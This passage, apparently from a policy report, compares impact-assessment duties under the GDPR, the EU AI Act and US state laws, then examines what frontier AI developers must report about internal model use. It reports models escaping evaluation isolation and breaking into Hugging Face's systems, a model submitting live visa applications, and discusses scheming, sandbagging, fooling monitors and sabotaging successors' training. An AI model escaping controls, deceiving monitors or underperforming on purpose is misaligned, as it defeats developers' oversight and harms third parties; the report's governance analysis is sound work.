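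Prior consultation therefore gives the authority a real chance to use strong powers before the processing starts. But the organisation itself judges whether it must consult. If the insurer concludes that hiding individual scores from managers brings the risk down to an acceptable level, it need not consult the authority. Canada's mitigation points also let an organisation's view of its own safeguards determine how much outside scrutiny it gets, but the GDPR goes further, because enough confidence in the safeguards removes the notice altogether. If the authority finds out that an organisation wrongly skipped the assessment or the consultation, it can impose a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of the organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

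The newer duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry one out before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The duty also applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain.

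Article 27 also requires the organisation to notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, of the results on a standard form. This duty applies whether or not the organisation thinks a high risk remains, which makes it a considerably better trigger than Article 36's. However, the authority has no duty to reply, and the organisation could start using the system as soon as it submits the form. The Act's standard fines cover the employer's duties under Article 26 but not those under Article 27, so any penalty for breaching Article 27 depends on national law.

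Most private employers fall outside Article 27 when they use AI on their own staff. An insurer would have to carry out an assessment for software that sets life insurance premiums, but not for software that scores its call-centre workers. Those workers would have to rely on the GDPR assessment and the notice under Article 26(7).

Both duties have been part of the EU's "digital omnibus", a set of proposals to simplify its technology laws, and American legislators have reconsidered a similar duty in Colorado.

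| Duty | What the authority receives | Must the organisation wait? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Nothing, unless it asks | No | In force since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 36 | A request for consultation, with the assessment | Yes, in the cases where it must consult | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The results, on a standard form | No | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
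| Colorado's 2024 AI law | The assessment, if the attorney general asked for it | No | Replaced before it took effect |

The European Commission has proposed common EU lists of the activities that do and do not need an assessment under the GDPR, along with a common template. National governments were still negotiating the wider package at the end of February, according to a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026). Until a change takes effect, Articles 35 and 36 apply as they stand. Common lists could help by leaving organisations less room to decide for themselves that an activity carries little risk. A common template would make assessments easier to compare, but also easier to fill in without much thought.

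Colorado's original law would have required companies that use AI in important decisions about jobs, loans or housing to write an impact assessment every year. The legislature first delayed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. Instead of a compulsory impact assessment, the new law requires companies to tell people that an automated system is in use and to explain decisions that go against them. The people affected will get this information directly, but they will see only their own decisions, and finding a pattern of discrimination requires comparing many people's.

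### Does writing an assessment change the writer?

Who has to write an assessment may matter more than who reads it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst distinguishes two aims of these assessments. The first is to make an organisation consider possible harm early enough to change a system's design. The second is to create a record from which governments can learn what organisations know, how they test their systems and what rules would be practical. Selbst expects companies' fear of liability to weaken the first aim, which fits Edelman's work on symbolic compliance. He thinks the second can partly survive, because officials can learn something about how an industry works even from a mediocre record.

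Environmental law offers a precedent for the first aim. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before approving major projects. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that this requirement gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence over decisions. But managers had a reason to listen to those specialists, because campaigners could take an agency to court over an inadequate statement and hold up the project. A data scientist in a Canadian department or a New York bank has no comparable threat to point to.

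*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) raises the related objection that an assessment holds an organisation to account only if an outside body can question the organisation, judge its answers and impose consequences. Without such a body, the organisation decides which effects count as "impacts" and can leave out the ones that matter most to other people.

The evidence from New York partly supports both sides. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. The law changed that company's conduct without any candidate having to read an audit. It is unclear whether this helped candidates, because the company did not make its tools fairer and nobody has to audit the people who make its hiring decisions in New York.

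Companies that paid for audits and then hid them still learned how their tools treat different groups, which they might not have found out otherwise. Some may have fixed or replaced a biased tool, which would have achieved Selbst's first aim in private. Others may have done nothing with the results. Either way, Selbst's second aim failed, because neither the city nor researchers could learn from results they never saw.

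A duty to publish may also discourage organisations from examining their tools, which the law is meant to make them do. If a bad result can help someone to sue, an employer may prefer to adjust the weights in its hiring process so that its tool falls outside the law's definition, and never commission an audit.

Canadian departments face less of this pressure, and the Treasury Board seems to learn from experience. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 risk questions and 41 on mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an older version. The 2023 changes to the directive followed its third review, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This is modest support for Selbst's second aim, but the Secretariat also consulted academics and civil society, and the new questions may have come more from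 those consultations than from completed assessments.

Researchers could test the first aim in Canada using documents that mostly exist already. Each department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch. If the Treasury Board released both versions, researchers could count the safeguards added in between and ask the project teams why they added them. They could also compare mitigation scores. If many departments scored just above the 80 percent line and hardly any just below it, they would probably be adjusting their answers to earn the deduction. They might have added a real safeguard or only interpreted the question more generously, so someone would have to check a sample of the systems.

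New York's experience suggests that organisations would be more candid in a confidential report to an authority, especially if the law prevented opponents from using the report in court. But campaigners, journalists and researchers could then no longer find what the authority had overlooked. Publication of the audits in New York helped the Comptroller's staff spot problems that the city had missed.

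## What must AI developers already report about internal use?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to send the state periodic summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models. The public cannot read these summaries or learn how many the state has received. New York's similar law and parts of an Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. European regulators can get more detail about internal use, but mostly when a developer brings a model to market. It is debatable whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is never brought to market.

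### The federal rule that never took effect

The first US attempt to require reporting was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would tell the bureau about any such training run under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days.

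Training a model would have triggered the duty even if the company never released the model. But the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and it never took effect.

### Who must report in California

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It kept the federal threshold, defining a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Both definitions can apply to a company that has released nothing. Only large developers must submit the internal-use summary, so a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few sales is exempt from this requirement.

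The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

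The definition covers a developer's "use" of a model as well as its deployment, so internal use clearly counts. But a model distorting safety tests or poisoning its successor's training data would count only if the developer could foresee that this might lead to harm on that scale.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one "extensively" internally. The law does not define "extensively".

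SB 53 sets no standard for any of this. The law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company could probably comply by writing that senior staff review internal use once a year. The company can face a penalty for breaking the promises in its published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

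The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. But SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore give a model to thousands of its own staff, and to outside testers, without publishing a transparency report.

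| Duty under SB 53 | Trigger | Does internal use alone trigger it? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Being a large frontier developer | The duty applies whether or not the company releases a model | The public |
| Transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Three months passing, or another schedule the developer sets | Yes, for large developers that have made an assessment | The state, in confidence |
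| Incident report | Discovering a critical safety incident | Yes, if the incident meets the law's definition | The state, in confidence |

### The internal-use summary

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks of internal use. This partly fills the gap left by the definition of "deploy". The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. The California Department of Technology directs developers to file through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

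The word "any" matters because SB 53 does not separately require developers to carry out an assessment. That duty comes from the developer's own framework. If the framework provides for a thorough assessment before each major internal launch, the state should receive a summary of it, but a developer whose framework provides for a brief annual review will have little to summarise in most quarters.

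California's law does not list what a summary must contain either, so a frontier developer decides which facts about its most powerful model to include. Canada, by comparison, asks its departments 106 questions about an automated benefits system. Under the California law, the developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter lies, but it may not stop a developer from leaving facts out.

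A fixed schedule can also delay the information. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. If a developer on a three-month schedule had sent a summary the day before, its next one would be due on May 23, more than six weeks after Anthropic published the model's system card. The law also calls for written updates "as appropriate", which might cover a model introduced between summaries, but the developer would probably decide what was appropriate.

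SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but does not expressly require it to review their summaries of internal use. The office could lawfully file a summary unread. The law also gives it no express power to ask follow-up questions or to delay a developer's plans. An official worried about a model described in a summary could still call the company, which might well answer.

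Even an unread summary could be useful inside the company, as Selbst hoped impact assessments would be. A safety team can use the deadline as a reason to ask other departments how they are using a model.

### Why the summaries are secret

Earlier versions of the bill relied more on publication. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents public disclosure by the largest companies as the core of the proposal. That summer, the bill's disclosure rules also covered risk assessments of models that developers used internally.

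Amendments on September 5, 2025 removed these assessments from the public requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The Assembly committee listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill, three more said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also describes a bill that legislators weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

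The legislature gave a different reason in the law itself, which is that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety if released. This concern is sensible, since an assessment might describe how a model escaped its controls or identify a security weakness that thieves could exploit. But SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The legislature could have applied the same rule to internal-use assessments. Because the safety argument justifies withholding only parts of them, the committee's account better explains why none of their contents are made public.

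Internal-use summaries are kept more secret than incident reports. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries, so a cautious official might conclude that the office should not share them.

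### When something goes wrong

A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count:

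- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

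An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested this definition. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

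California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text makes that plausible. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion falls outside them. The fourth comes closer to applying, but a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. The developer or the state would also have to decide whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

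The September 2025 amendments are partly responsible, because they limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause harm. Yet an escape that harms nobody can be the most useful to report, since there is still time to prevent a worse one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

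### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 also protects employees, who may know things that a summary leaves out. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a whistleblower shows in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

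A "covered" employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may not qualify, and late amendments removed protection for contractors. An older California law still protects all employees who report a suspected breach of any statute, so the title of Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) is a little too strong. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the older law covers reports of false statements about catastrophic risk, or of a company breaking its own framework. The engineer would therefore be protected if they reported that a summary was false, but might not be if they reported a danger that broke no rule.

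The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it, whereas workers and local governments can sue under WARN. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident as required.

### New York and Illinois

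All three state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, compares the laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main addition to California's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 1, 2026 | – |
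| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Annual independent audits |

IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that Governor Hochul approved New York's law on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought it close to California's. The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the law's text, published by the State Senate, exempts those reports from public disclosure.

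In California, a developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This difference could make it easier for a New York regulator to reject a vague paragraph about internal use.

Registration is the larger change. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. A large developer that runs an unreleased frontier model in a Manhattan office is operating it, so the duty applies even if the model is never released. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner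 if the model changes owner or the information in the statement materially changes.

How much this reveals about internal use will depend on what information the state's new AI office decides to require. The office could ask which unreleased models a company's staff are using and for what. The law also lets the office make rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own.

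New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but New York's law would not necessarily have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) shows that the law's definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury. When the governor signed the bill, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

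New York's law is narrower than California's in some respects. FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the law exempts universities engaged in research, lacks California's whistleblower provisions, and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The geographic limit may help the law survive a constitutional challenge, since American courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade.

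Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors will examine every year whether a company follows its own safety framework, including any promises it makes about internal use. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

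Illinois will require developers to make disclosures to the state from January 2027, when its whistleblower rules also start, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The rules on frameworks and audits start a year later.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It has no rule specifically for a developer's use of its own unreleased models, so what developers must report about that use depends on how one reads several general provisions.

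One argument against coverage, which Kodama and Chen point out, is that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) similarly excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. A developer that uses an unreleased model to do AI research seems to fit both exclusions. Another argument is that a model running on American servers for American staff has little obvious connection to the EU market.

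The argument that the Act covers internal use draws on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It says the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code behind a commercial chatbot, or produces training data for the chatbot's next version, arguably falls outside this exemption. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so this argument is weaker than one based on an article of the Act.

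Internal use of a model that is also on sale in the EU is easier to classify. The research exclusions apply only before release. After release, Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development or use, as well as from its sale. The Act therefore probably covers internal use of a released model but not of one that stays in the laboratory. Models that stay in the laboratory but support a commercial product are harder to classify.

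If the Act does apply, the European Commission should learn about a model early. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice could arrive before training ends and before staff start using the model. But the Commission would mainly learn that the model exists, and a developer that never intends to sell the model in Europe could argue that it need not give notice.

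### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies. The code covers some of the same dangers as SB 53, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation.

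The EU's Code of Practice requires more specific information about internal use than any of the American laws. Under Measure 7.1, a developer must give the AI Office a report on each model that describes how the company has used it and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also describe the versions that staff use and how their risks and safeguards differ from those of the public versions. An official could learn, for example, that researchers are using a version with fewer safeguards to help train its successor.

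The report is normally due when the model goes on the market, so this information may come months after internal use began. Other duties in the code apply earlier. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory should continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Its security measures must also protect against insider threats, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. However, a developer could fulfil both duties without telling the AI Office anything at the time.

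The code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A serious breach must therefore be reported even if nobody is hurt. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities after the Hugging Face incident. It adds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

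The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a far larger penalty than California's $1 million.

### What is known about filings and enforcement

Nobody outside the California government and the developers can say how many internal-use summaries the state has received, which companies sent them, or what they contain. SB 53 requires no public count. California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under the law by early December 2026, but the attorney general would have trouble showing that a summary was missing if the developer had chosen its own schedule.

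The recipients show some signs of becoming better able to understand what they get. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, notes that one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. One specialist cannot assess every large developer's models, but can tell when a summary leaves important questions unanswered. The study also argues that California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape its approach for years.

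New York's AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It opened registration on November 10. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. States might also learn from one another's confidential reports, which Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests they exchange through an existing platform for financial regulators.

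The federal government has returned to the subject, but only for incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that, in response, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and asked a senior defence official to design a process for doing so. California's definition would probably not have required a report of this incident either, because no one was hurt.

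California may soon change its definition. In September the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding more loss-of-control incidents to it and on having outside experts verify developers' risk assessments. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They include wider incident reporting and more transparency about AI that helps build its successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

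The first official figures under SB 53 are due at about the same time. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries. If the incident report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had no serious incidents, failed to report them, or had incidents like the one at Hugging Face that the law does not count.

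## What would the proposals for fuller reporting require?

California's law lets a frontier developer decide what its internal-use summaries contain. Several proposals, none of which is law, would narrow that choice. The most specific would require developers to report to the federal government every quarter how much of their research is done by AI systems working on their own, and what share of that work people check. Of the main federal bills, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly have government staff test a model before the developer's own employees use it.

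Four proposals discuss reporting in the most detail. Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, published theirs in April 2025, before California had a law. Charnock and colleagues list the questions that a developer should answer. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, proposes a federal law in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

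| Proposal | Who reports | What | When | To whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Companies with highly advanced AI, voluntarily | A system card, test results and rules on who may use the model | By the time staff start using the model | Staff with access; selected government agencies | Agencies can prepare for emergencies |
| Charnock and colleagues | Frontier developers | Answers to 15 questions | After a significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | The public in summary; regulators and trusted experts in detail | Nothing automatic |
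| Delaney and colleagues | Developers under the California, New York or EU rules | An argument, with evidence, that internal use is acceptably safe | Within 14 days if the last argument no longer holds; otherwise every three months | Regulators; the public in redacted form | Whatever existing law provides |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers that have started training a model with 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in a year | Figures on the automation of AI research | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator, in confidence | Possible examination, stricter reporting or new standards |

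### A system card before staff get access

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model or soon afterwards. Stix and colleagues want a company to write one before its own staff start using the model. An internal team would run safety tests and report to an oversight board, preferably of outside experts, which would decide whether to allow internal use. The tests should look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model might underperform on purpose, which would make the other results unreliable.

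The card would go to the staff allowed to use the model, who may not know what dangerous things it can do or how other departments plan to use it. The other three proposals do not include staff among the recipients. That seems a mistake, because staff are the most likely to notice if the model's behaviour does not match the card.

The government would be less sure of receiving information. Selected agencies would get the card, the test results and the rules on access once internal use had become a matter of national security. But the oversight board would direct what the company shares, so the company's appointees would decide whether the government is told anything, unless officials also sit on the board, which the proposal allows. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with security, energy or permits in return for openness. This might persuade a company that is short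 of electricity, but a company that needs no help could still withhold the information.

Under the proposal, Claude Mythos Preview would have had a card by February 24 instead of April 7. The card would probably have been short, since Anthropic had allowed only 24 hours for its alignment review. It could not have covered anything staff noticed over the following weeks, so an early card needs a later update.

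### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues define internal use by task, counting only tasks they call "privileged". These include AI research, machine-learning engineering, model evaluation, safety research, and work on training data and core infrastructure. An unreleased model that only drafted marketing copy would not count.

Their 15 questions fall into four categories. For each, they suggest what developers should share only with regulators or trusted experts.

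| Category | Sample question | What to keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing power for running models in-house goes to these models? | Exact computing figures; for a short time, how the model relates to public ones |
| Usage | Which kinds of task do the models perform? | Where they work in the training process, and how independently |
| Safety mitigations | Have you tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | How particular monitors and filters work |
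| Governance | Which uses do you prohibit? | Which employees have access; details of audits |

A developer that finds 15 questions too many could start with four. It would say how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', what safeguards it has, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a figure. A compliance department could answer the others in general terms that would fit almost any model. The question about planned responses is still worth asking, because a regulator could hold the developer to its answer if the behaviour later appeared.

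Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report over an extra chapter in each system card. A model might speed up research for a year without contributing directly to any product, in which case no system card would mention it.

### One report for three sets of rules

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ask developers to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case would deal separately with a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer would consider means, motive and opportunity.

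Suppose the danger is that a model sabotages its successor's training. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, that it has no inclination to do so, or that monitoring would catch it. The first argument will weaken as models improve. Evidence about inclination comes partly from "honeypot" tests, which give a model what looks like an unobserved chance to misbehave, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test. Monitoring can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues therefore want evidence on all three, so that the safety case still holds if one part is wrong.

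The guide lists measurements that a regulator could compare from one report to the next. They include the share of the company's own programming tasks that the model can complete, and how much computing power is used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. Developers would also report odd behaviour by the model during internal use. The threshold for reporting would be deliberately low, so that reports would cover attempted escapes that harmed nobody, which California's incident rules mostly leave out.

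Developers would have to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they had left out any of the evidence on the list. The second requirement is especially useful because it would make clear what an omission means. Readers of New York's layoff notices, for example, cannot tell whether a blank automation box means "no" or "we didn't answer".

A developer would have 14 days to send a new safety case if a riskier model or a serious unforeseen incident undermined the old one. If the 14 days ran from the day staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the report would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the public system card. A quarterly report could largely repeat the previous one if nothing important had changed.

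The safety standard is more questionable. A developer would need to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This spares developers from proving that a model poses no risk at all. But if a competitor released something dangerous, the standard would become easier to meet even though the developer's own model was no safer. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry, that a company will excuse its weak governance by pointing to a rival's.

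The guide goes beyond the legal minimum, and a developer is free to ignore it. New York's AI office can make rules, so it might be able to require some of the guide's contents. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

### Quarterly filings on automated research

American listed companies file a financial report each quarter (Form 10-Q) and must announce certain major events within four business days (Form 8-K). Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply the same timetable to the automation of AI research. A developer would file figures every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in the share of its research done by AI.

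The blueprint gives three reasons for singling out research. Automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, including cyberattacks and weapons, until models outpace the government's safety standards. People also tend to check less of the work as AI does more of it, so the best time to start collecting figures is before that happens. Finally, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and much of the evidence is inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep it private.

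Developers would mainly report things an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. They could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time that AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a developer's training code in one quarter, and staff review 200 of them, or 20 percent. In the next quarter the agents make 5,000 changes and staff review 400, or 8 percent. The developer could truthfully tell the public that it had doubled its human oversight, while the filing would show the regulator that unreviewed changes had risen from 800 to 4,600.

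A review rate doesn't show whether staff picked the riskiest changes or understood what they reviewed. The developer would therefore also report whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research process, whether the volume and speed of that output leave time for a proper check, and whether reviewers have enough information to judge its safety. These answers are harder to audit than a percentage, but a regulator could compare them with the figures. For example, the developer could not credibly claim that an engineer who had to approve 500 changes a day had time to assess each one.

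The comparison with company filings is imperfect. Investors read a 10-Q because they have money at stake, and they can sell their shares or sue, but a confidential AI filing would have very few readers. The blueprint partly compensates for this by requiring public summaries of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, and by having the government publish aggregate figures every year. The regulator could also examine the developer's records if it had questions about a filing.

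Financial reporting also suggests that the definition of a material change deserves more attention than the timetable. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, cite the argument that investors need companies to treat more things as material, and that the frequency of reports matters less. A deadline of four business days won't help if developers rarely decide that anything material has happened.

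Under the blueprint, a developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. If a truthful filing led to the discovery that a developer had broken its own safety framework, however, the regulator could still act on the breach. Filing also wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Still, because filings would be confidential, developers would have less reason to hide bad results than employers have under New York's public bias audits.

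The blueprint's spending threshold would also cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California exempts from sending internal-use summaries.

### What the federal bills would do about internal use

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ considerably in how they treat internal use.

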